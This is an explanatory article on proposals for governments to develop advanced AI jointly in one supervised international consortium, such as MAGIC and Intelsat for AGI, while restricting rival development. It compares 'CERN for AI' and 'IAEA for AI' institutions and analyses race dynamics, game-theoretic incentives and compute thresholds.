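# International consortia to develop safe AI jointly while rival development is restricted

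## What is being proposed

Some researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together in one supervised organisation, and forbid or limit comparable work everywhere else. The proposal combines a joint project with a restraint. The joint project is an organisation of several states that itself develops advanced AI, using shared money, computers and scientists. The restraint is a binding limit on AI development outside that organisation, whether by companies or national laboratories. A joint project becomes an exclusive project if the restraint leaves it as the only body allowed to develop AI above a set limit.

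Joint development and restrictions on rivals can be proposed separately. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, and presents the prohibition as the only solution. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes that developers keep competing under common safety standards that grow stricter as systems become more capable. People who want both joint development and restrictions argue that a shared laboratory could work carefully only if nobody were racing it, and that states would accept a ban more readily if they had a stake in what the laboratory produced.

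*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the clearest version of the idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the paper quotes one that describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, presents a contrasting design.

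### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. In 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4. By April 2026 they included Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic withheld from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion.

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many domains with little human direction. If told to raise a shop's sales, it might study the accounts, rewrite the website, negotiate with suppliers and buy advertisements, choosing each step itself. A program that flags suspicious card payments is narrow AI, because it does one job in one domain.

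Developers train these systems by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second without a break, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days.

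A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the draft treaty in the Forethought note, for example, a member state would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Rule-makers like to base rules on compute because big training runs need many specialised chips, which, unlike ideas, inspectors can find and count.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The Paris laboratory Mistral releases its weights publicly, and TVN24's *Europejskie partnerstwo AI. W planach "wielki model fizyczny"* explains that anyone can download such a model and run it on their own hardware. Theft is a danger for an exclusive project, because a single stolen copy of the weights would give outsiders its work.

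Verified AI is AI whose compliance with a stated safety specification is supported by a proof or a quantified bound, relative to a model of the world. For example, the makers of software that controls an insulin pump might prove that it never delivers more than a certain dose in an hour, provided that the pump and the sensor behave as their model assumes. The proof covers only what is in the specification, and it fails if the model of the pump is wrong. Writing an equivalent specification for a general agent, which may act almost anywhere, is far harder.

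### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as a body that would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. They note limitations of each feature, some of them serious.

The most important feature of MAGIC is its exclusive right to train AI above a set amount of compute (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP). Doing so anywhere else in the world would be illegal. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines most AI developers rent, to block larger training runs, and would verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also track advanced chips and withhold them from states that stayed out or broke the rules. A September 2023 article in TIME arguing for MAGIC compares this with biology, where governments ban research on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while ordinary regulators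 oversee most drug research.

The weak point is the reliance on a compute limit, which works only while compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms keep allowing developers to build more capable models with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and would lower the limit over time. But a lower limit would apply to more developers, making it harder to keep the assurance that most AI work can carry on.

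The second feature is a focus on safety, which would determine the order of MAGIC's work. Its researchers would begin with models at about the level of the largest existing ones (GPT-4, when the paper appeared) and try to make them more interpretable, so that people can understand their internal workings, and bounded, so that people can know the limits of the models' abilities. The first target would be a model that matches existing capabilities and is provably safe. MAGIC would move slowly to more capable models only after reaching that target. If its researchers could not prove the model safe, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

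Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer designs and claim only that such designs are theoretically possible. They add that these designs could not compete with today's opaque systems if those systems received more compute. Without the ban, MAGIC's models would therefore lose to ones built carelessly. A method for getting the same performance out of a smaller opaque model would also be a hazard, because if it leaked, it could make the largest models considerably stronger.

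MAGIC's third feature is security. It would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, divide its scientists into compartments, check their backgrounds, monitor their lives outside work, and bind them to secrecy under threat of prison. It would be based in a neutral country, and the paper mentions Singapore. The paper acknowledges that this secrecy and centralisation might slow safety research, and it allows for a variant with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though with less control.

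The fourth feature is collective membership. A treaty would create MAGIC, perhaps championed by the United States and China with a first coalition of supporters, and every other country would get an early and credible promise that it could join. Members would share the benefits. The paper predicts that these would start with scientific results from narrow systems, such as an extension of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Economic gains from general systems would come later, if those systems proved safe enough. Because wide membership makes tight security harder, the paper proposes a compromise in which many states take part in the moratorium but few people take part in the most advanced research. A state could therefore give up its own frontier programme and still have no access to the research inside MAGIC.

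### What would stay legal, and what the authors leave out

Most current AI development would remain legal under MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of narrow AI that would be unaffected. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), adds a middle band of larger models, which companies could develop once they had convinced a regulator that the risks were acceptably low. Although its cover date is 2025, the paper makes its recommendations to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

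The assurance concerns what a system is for, but the rule is based on the number of calculations. A very large model of protein chemistry might exceed the limit despite being narrow, while an efficient general agent might stay under it. Hausenloy and colleagues justify leaving smaller models alone by arguing that these act under supervision rather than autonomously, and that people can largely control them. They were judging the models of 2023. Persuasion's 2026 essay describes the leading companies as making their systems as autonomous as possible, so anyone setting a limit now would have to reassess whether smaller models can be left alone.

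The MAGIC paper explicitly does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, or which laws and rules would enforce one. It offers only a plausible route, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria, which then become the basis for a treaty. Miotti gave a timeline for a similar sequence, with most of the major AI powers signing within twelve months of the 2023 summit, but no such treaty followed. Three years later, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot."

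The authors call MAGIC one possible scenario. They think it could exist alongside an inspectorate, an international body that checks other developers but builds no frontier AI itself.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's design, Intelsat for AGI, is named after the intergovernmental satellite-communications organisation founded in the 1960s. It would begin as a US-led coalition of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, though major decisions would need wider agreement. MAGIC would run its own laboratory, whereas Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps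 three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Its explicit aim is to build superintelligence. Members would still ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop such training would lose all AI-related trade with it. The author accepts that the plan would speed up AI development, but considers this worthwhile if it gives the project a long enough lead to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. The MAGIC proposal calls for a pause until there is proof of safety; the Forethought plan has no such condition, although its draft treaty requires extensive testing. The author only "tentatively" considers the project feasible and desirable.

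### What exists today

By early December 2026, no body combined joint development of safe AI with restrictions on rival development. The closest thing to a joint project was the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched it on 2 December with more than €1 billion in announced resources, some of it in computing time and engineering help instead of cash, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, should open in the second quarter of 2027, and is part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. That purpose makes it an additional competitor, whereas an exclusive project would limit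 competition.

The laboratory's size also supports this conclusion. The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years. On chips that performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a full year's allowance would be about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a third of the amount at which the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI would require approval for a single model. Faster chips would raise the figure, and the laboratory's industrial partners will add computing time, but the laboratory also has to divide its allowance among many research projects.

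Other international efforts are easy to mistake for the proposal. The phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, has at least five meanings, according to RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025). The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 researchers that assesses AI, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, as Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported in September. The initiative described in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) would widen scientists' access to advanced computing. None of these efforts would bring frontier development into a single organization.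 That idea has also come up within the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that one possible endgame was for the main laboratories to merge or channel their work through a single international consortium, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

### The questions to settle

Whether the proposal is a good one depends first on whether it needs both the joint project and the ban on rival development. If a ban alone would remove most of the danger, or if inspectors could make competing companies safe enough, there is little reason to create a monopoly. It also depends on whether anyone can build general agents whose safety outsiders can check. If nobody can, the project would wait under the MAGIC proposal, perhaps for a very long time, and its members would have to keep enforcing a ban with few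 benefits to show for it.

If the technical work succeeds, the members would jointly own a system more capable than any other in the world. It would then matter a great deal who could give it orders and whether the other members could stop them. It would also matter whether the project could protect the system's weights from foreign spies, its own staff, and a host government that might seize the machines on its soil. States outside the core group would want to know what they would receive for giving up their own programmes, and who would guarantee it.

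Past cases give some evidence on whether states will place a dangerous technology under common ownership, and on how joint scientific and industrial projects have fared once governments built them. The last question, which the MAGIC paper sets aside, is whether the United States, China and the companies now in the lead would agree to any of this.

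## Which bodies are called a CERN or an IAEA for AI

Most proposals for an international AI body borrow the name of one of two existing organisations. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva where more than 20 member states jointly fund machines too expensive for any one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites.

People use each name for proposed bodies with very different functions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The phrase now refers to a safety institute, a network of supercomputers, a European competitor to the American companies, or a single laboratory that would absorb all the others. "IAEA for AI" is used more consistently, but it can still mean anything from a committee that writes voluntary standards to an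 agency that can cut off a country's supply of chips.

### Three tests

A body called a CERN or an IAEA for AI can be classified by whether it builds frontier AI itself, whether it alone has the right to do so, and whom it binds.

An organisation that examines other people's models, or lends computers to scientists, does not build frontier AI, however impressive its equipment.

A laboratory is exclusive only if it has a sole legal right to development. Even a laboratory years ahead of everyone is not exclusive if competitors are free to catch up. The right may apply only above some limit, as it would for MAGIC above 10²⁴ FLOP.

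Some bodies have no binding authority. Others bind their member states and, through national law, the companies in those states. A few would put pressure on countries that never joined, usually by withholding chips or trade.

The answers give five main kinds of body. An inspectorate builds no frontier AI, but its rules bind those who do. A safety research institute and a shared computing facility also build no frontier AI, and their rules bind only their own staff and users. The tests do not separate these two, but a research institute employs scientists to study AI, while a computing facility lends computers to scientists who work elsewhere. A joint developer with competitors builds frontier AI while others remain free to do the same. An exclusive project builds frontier AI while a restraint stops everyone else from building it.

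A separate body can enforce that restraint. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, describes a scheme in which a CERN for AI would bring frontier training runs together in one facility, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA would supervise the sharing of the resulting models. Under the scheme, only countries that had signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

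### The vocabulary of 2023

Much of the later debate uses categories from a 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern research and its spread: studying safety, building scientific consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then groups these functions into four model institutions.

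A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would develop or distribute advanced systems, particularly for societies that the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing AI's risks.

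None of the four would have a sole right to build frontier AI. The Collaborative might build it, but Ho and colleagues were unsure how much that would help. They marked joint development only as a "maybe" for three of their four goals for international governance (spreading benefits, ensuring safety and managing geopolitical risk). They assigned restraint to a different institution, the Governance Organization, which would control chips and other inputs. More speculatively, they suggested that a share in collective development might persuade states to accept the rules.

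Ho and colleagues also used precedents differently from later writers. They listed CERN as a model for the AI Safety Project, which would do safety research, rather than for the Collaborative, which might build frontier systems. They cited the IAEA's standards and inspections as a precedent for the Governance Organization. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank was their precedent for the Collaborative, because the agency holds a dangerous material and supplies it to states.

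### Counting the meanings of "CERN for AI"

Two organisations have since tried to establish what people mean by "a CERN for AI". According to a reply posted under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that used the phrase. The reply lists four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep European computing competitive, and a joint project to build frontier models. The writer used the chatbot Claude to compose the reply, so the institute's own categories may be worded differently.

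The counterweight and the joint project would both build models, so they seem to differ mainly in motive. The four descriptions leave open whether others may keep building models, which is the point that distinguishes MAGIC from another competitor. The writer adds that almost nobody openly argues for the version that would merge the leading companies and pause other development.

RAND reviewed the history of CERN and the overlapping descriptions of an AI equivalent before settling on its five concepts. It then proposed comparing them using Michael Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that judges how attractive a market is by five pressures on a firm: rivalry among existing competitors, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND proposed using the tool to assess how valuable each kind of organisation might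 be and to find the coordination problems its founders would have to solve.

The tool suits some bodies better than others. A public laboratory that offered its own models would face all five pressures. It would buy chips from a few powerful suppliers, its users could switch to a company's model or download a free one, and new competitors could appear at any time. An inspectorate sells nothing, so there is less to analyze. If the project were exclusive, the law would exclude rivals and newcomers, and its founders would have to worry about whether that law held rather than about sales.

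### Inspectorates

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes in detail how an inspectorate built on national regulation might work. Before a frontier training run, companies would notify their government and assess the risks. They would also improve their security against theft, report how they used large data centres, and eventually need approval to release a model.

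An International AI Agency would then make the national regimes consistent and check that states enforced them. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and moving on to audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also have a mandate to promote research and share the benefits.

Belfield describes one technique auditors could use to check for secret work without seeing what a company was computing. They would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips and learn only whether each chip was in use. A chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

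This agency would not build frontier AI. Its power over states would come from a separate treaty, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the "NPT" of the paper's title). Only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Registries, random audits and features built into the chips would help track where they went. States that stayed outside the arrangement would lose access to these chips.

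Belfield thinks the chip industry is easier to control than the nuclear industry. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls. But he assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous concentrations of chips. He accepts that the case for all these institutions would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, removed that need.

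Ho and colleagues were more cautious about monitoring. They expected it to be very difficult between major geopolitical rivals, though they thought such rivals might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The essay attacking the CERN idea proposes an international agreement on red lines first, followed by an inspectorate.

### Research institutes and shared computers

Many people who call for a CERN for AI want a place to study AI safety. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes an institute that would produce things companies have little commercial reason to make, including benchmarks of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. It would own some computing equipment. As an intergovernmental organisation, it would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory.

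Such an institute would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies to let its researchers examine theirs. Companies have reason to refuse, because evaluators may need a copy of a model and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Even if companies published their safety concerns, outside researchers would learn of them later than the companies' own staff. Good scientists may not want to work behind the frontier, and those who join the institute leave the companies where they might have noticed a danger first. Ho and colleagues wrote that their AI Safety Project could also struggle to get access to models and could draw researchers away from companies.

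Chatham House notes that governments could require companies to share information, as aerospace regulation does. That would ease the access problem, but it would also change the answer to the third test, because an institute that could demand a company's models would have one of the main powers of an inspectorate.

Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, separates research from rule-making but links them in a cycle. Researchers study the risks and make recommendations, and regulators act on these and then fund research on the questions that remain. Frazier concludes that an international body would do the research better than national or local ones, and looks to CERN for lessons in how to run it.

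Shared computing facilities are more modest. The European Union's AI Factories give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, and *Compute for Good* recommends using them to try out possible designs for a future CERN for AI. It proposes lowering the minimum project size for applicants and reserving computing time for the EU's AI Office to evaluate frontier systems. GCSP also counts ICAIN, a Swiss-led network that shares computing power for AI research, among existing projects that use the CERN analogy.

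The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science fits this section least well. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed it in October 2026 at a science forum in Japan, IANS reported. Their ministers pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools, scientific data, computers and experimental facilities. The rest of the declaration covers new ways to fund science and the training of young scientists. It includes the term "super intelligence", but ministers applied the term to technology that was already speeding up research.

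The declaration consists of pledges. It creates no laboratory and reserves no work for anyone. Six of the nine countries that would found Intelsat for AGI endorsed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The other three, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, did not, and neither did China. Agreeing to give scientists more access is a much smaller concession than giving up a national AI industry, so the endorsements are weak evidence that these countries would join an exclusive project.

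### Joint developers with competitors: the European plans

The European plan for a CERN for AI began in July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included it in her political guidelines. Seven weeks later the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the first detailed version of the plan, which it announced in *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). Pataki, Reddel and colleagues, who wrote this version, wanted the EU to pool money and talent to develop world-class, trustworthy models, with room for like-minded countries outside the Union.

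Their motives were largely economic and strategic. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki objected that earlier proposals were limited to AI for science. They cited former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that Europe might come to depend entirely on foreign models. A later blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, would make the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for research partnerships, and give it €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would develop AI jointly, but nothing in the plan would stop an American or Chinese company from training a larger model.

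Europe has so far built mostly computing capacity. The Commission has backed AI Factories and planned much larger "gigafactories". *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that these initiatives fall far short of a CERN. It lists the features that matter, including a founding treaty, purely public funding that lasts for decades, independence from industry and from any single government, and a single site for people and machines.

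The European Future AI Initiative is closer to the original idea because it will work on frontier models. It would still fail that author's tests, because it relies partly on industrial partners and because the governments are considering only five years of computing time. Its announced resources are roughly a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning capable countries other than the United States and China. They would pool their computers and researchers and concentrate on approaches that do not require matching the leaders' scale. They would sell reliable AI to valuable industries, which need to trust and control a system before they use it widely. The blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus, but Airbus is the closer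 parallel because European governments supported it as a competitor to American firms.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* presents the same plan. It cites more than €20 billion of European computing capacity and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. That figure overstates the bridge powers' strength, because it includes people who were born there and now work for American companies. The plan's backers also warn that the partners can still afford frontier training but may not be able to later. According to the more pessimistic reply about the Simon Institute's catalogue, a new laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless other developers paused.

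### Projects that could become exclusive

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out frontier training runs in highly secure facilities. It would start as a pilot, alongside competitors, and grow if the pilot went well. A later phase would "fold in remaining projects", and the last would seek agreements with adversaries. If everything went to plan, the partnership might become the only frontier developer among the allies, and the agreements could extend limits to the adversaries. Its classification therefore depends on the phase.

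Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho while working at OpenAI, later used the CERN label for something much more ambitious than a safety research project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes merging the frontier efforts of many countries and companies into a single civilian project that would be secure, safe and transparent. The project would build frontier AI. If every leading developer joined, it would be exclusive at first, but new companies could start competing with it unless the law prevented them.

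High costs might keep most newcomers out even without a ban. Belfield calculated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of electricity and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups and universities could not pay for that, but a large state or one of the richest companies could, and an exclusive project would have most reason to fear those competitors.

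The joint laboratory proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is harder to classify. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) imagine countries that have already decided to cooperate ambitiously on highly advanced AI. They compare a shared laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", and discuss how to keep sensitive information from leaking and how the laboratory would respond to threats to global security. They draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for its governance and operating rules. Many countries run their own Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, so these are a precedent for containing dangerous work but not for confining it to one place.

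The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an earlier CIGI paper, is clearer about exclusivity. It suggests four tiers of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Countries would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. They would prohibit systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity, even in the laboratory, until adequate safety measures existed.

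The tiers follow risk more directly than MAGIC's limit on training compute does, but they are harder to apply. As Belfield points out, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then a thief could have copied it. Governments would probably have to use compute to decide in advance which projects belonged in the joint laboratory.

The table applies the three tests to the main examples.

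| Body | Builds frontier AI? | Sole right to build it? | Whom it binds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody | Safety research institute |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | No | No | Participating states; others through chip controls | Inspectorate |
| EU AI Factories | No | No | Only their users | Shared computing facility |
| Kyoto Vision | No | No | Nobody; it consists of pledges | A declaration, without a body |
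| European Future AI Initiative | Plans to | No | Only its participants | Joint developer with competitors |
| US-led partnership (Belfield) | Yes | Not at first | At first, only its participants | Joint developer that might become exclusive |
| Merged civilian project (Brundage) | Yes | Only if a restraint accompanies the merger | The countries and companies that merge their work | Joint developer or exclusive project |
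| Joint laboratory under CIGI's framework convention | Yes | Yes, for very high-risk AI | Signatory states | Exclusive project |
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Signatory states; others through chip controls | Exclusive project |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP unless it approves an exception | Member states; others through trade restrictions | Exclusive project |

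## Why joint development is paired with a ban on rivals

Proponents of pairing a joint project with a ban on rivals argue that developers who fear losing a race spend less on safety, so governments have reason to stop the race. A ban could stop it, but states may abandon a ban that denies them a valuable technology and gives them little in return. A shared laboratory would give them something in return, but without a ban it would only add another competitor. Proponents also argue that one supervised project is less likely to cause a catastrophe than several competing ones.

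People who accept the first steps of this argument often reject its conclusion. For example, a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research nonprofit, would halt dangerous development first and leave any joint project until much later.

### Competition makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

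A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then has to worry only about the runner-up, which trails it by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can catch up by choosing s − d. Winning that way is worth s − d to the runner-up on average, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore cut its safety and overtake whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader has to keep its own safety level at or below d/e to stay ahead.

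When µ and enmity (e) both equal 1, the average gap between two teams is 1/3, so the winner causes a disaster 67% of the time. With three teams, the average gap between the best and second best shrinks to 1/4, and the risk rises to 75%. With five teams it is 83%, because more teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Lowering e to 1/2 reduces the risk with two teams from 67% to about 42%. These percentages follow from the values chosen and are not forecasts.

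The proposal raises d/e in two ways. Banning rival development widens the gap (d) by holding rivals back, and shared ownership lowers enmity (e) because a state loses less when the winning project is one it partly owns.

In general, *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity don't always increase the danger, but they can, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other. Inspections alone might therefore fail to calm a race, because inspectors who showed competitors how close they were, but had no power to stop them, might encourage them to cut corners.

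Some of the model's assumptions favour its conclusion. It assumes that each team chooses only once and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts everyone equally. It also assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to build a safe system, reducing the number of teams helps much less.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full pause to a full race. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Permanent joint restraint is not an equilibrium in that case if the firms start level. At intermediate hazards, both racing and going slowly are equilibria. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety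 research moves almost as fast as development can, so better safety research would not end the race by itself.

Outside the models, much of the evidence comes from developers' own statements. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). These statements fit the theory, though an executive risks little by favouring a slowdown he does not expect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race between states to leave less time for safety research and divert money from it. They also expect more secrecy, which would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

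Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are really racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They trace the story of a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in telling it. They worry that China may start to race if it comes to believe the story.

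Companies still compete even if that objection holds, but it affects how a joint project should begin. A project that left China out and openly aimed at superintelligence, as Intelsat for AGI would at first, might help start the race it was meant to win.

### What would make restraint worthwhile

A hypothetical game between two states illustrates the role of shared benefits. Each state chooses whether to restrain its AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to each state, with State A's value first.

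| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

States A and B would both prefer mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 3, to a race, which gives each 2. But if B restrains, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race.

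If any state that restrains itself receives a benefit, b, mutual restraint is worth 3 + b to each state. When b is greater than 1, neither state can gain by breaking away, so mutual restraint is stable. Restraint alone is worth b, so when b is greater than 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does.

When the benefit b is between 1 and 2, each state wants to restrain only if it is confident enough that the other will. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 3q + b on average and racing is worth 2 + 2q, so restraint is better when q is greater than 2 − b. A has to be more than 80% sure of B's restraint if b is 1.2, but only more than 20% sure if b is 1.8. Larger shared benefits therefore reduce the trust that inspections have to create, so benefits and inspections can partly replace one another.

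The game assumes that there are only two states, which choose once and value the outcomes identically. It also assumes that states receive the benefit b reliably, and only if they restrain themselves, so somebody must be able to detect cheating. The condition that b exceed 2 is especially demanding, because a state that restrains itself must receive the benefit even if the other races. A joint laboratory may have little to offer if its main partner has just left to compete with it. The size of b in practice depends on what the project would share.

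A penalty would work as well as a benefit. If sanctions reduce a racing state's payoff by more than 1, mutual restraint is stable without a joint project. Sanctions that severe are plausible against a small country that imports its chips, but much less so against the United States or China, which would be the main powers imposing them. The case for a shared laboratory is therefore strongest for the states that are hardest to punish.

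Fear of disaster can also make mutual restraint stable, even without any benefit. Suppose that, if either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 4(1 − p), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p is above 25%. But mutual racing also stays stable, because a state that restrains itself alone still gets 0.

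*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar result with different payoffs. It compares players who always develop safely with players who never do. If the highest chance of disaster in the game is below about 51%, only mutual unsafe development is stable. Between 51% and 92%, mutual safe development is stable too, and above 92% it is the only stable outcome. In the wide middle range, states that fear disaster could settle on either outcome and would need a treaty or something like it to reach the better one.

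### Why a ban is hard to sustain on its own

The MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues would set two thresholds for training runs. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would monitor runs closely, require detailed reports and carry out regular audits. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be prohibited by default. The paper does not explicitly give a number for either threshold, but it suggests requiring cloud companies to block runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is in effect the Horizon Threshold.

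This limit was already strict in 2023. Belfield's comparison of future training runs with GPT-4 implies that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. It estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and people can already download many of these.

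The limit also weakens every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit would have to fall just as fast to keep out models of the same ability. The next table shows this for threefold and sixfold yearly progress, and how long a run at the limit would take on 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, working at full speed. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

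| Years after the limit is set | Limit with threefold progress | Time on 16 chips | Limit with sixfold progress | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
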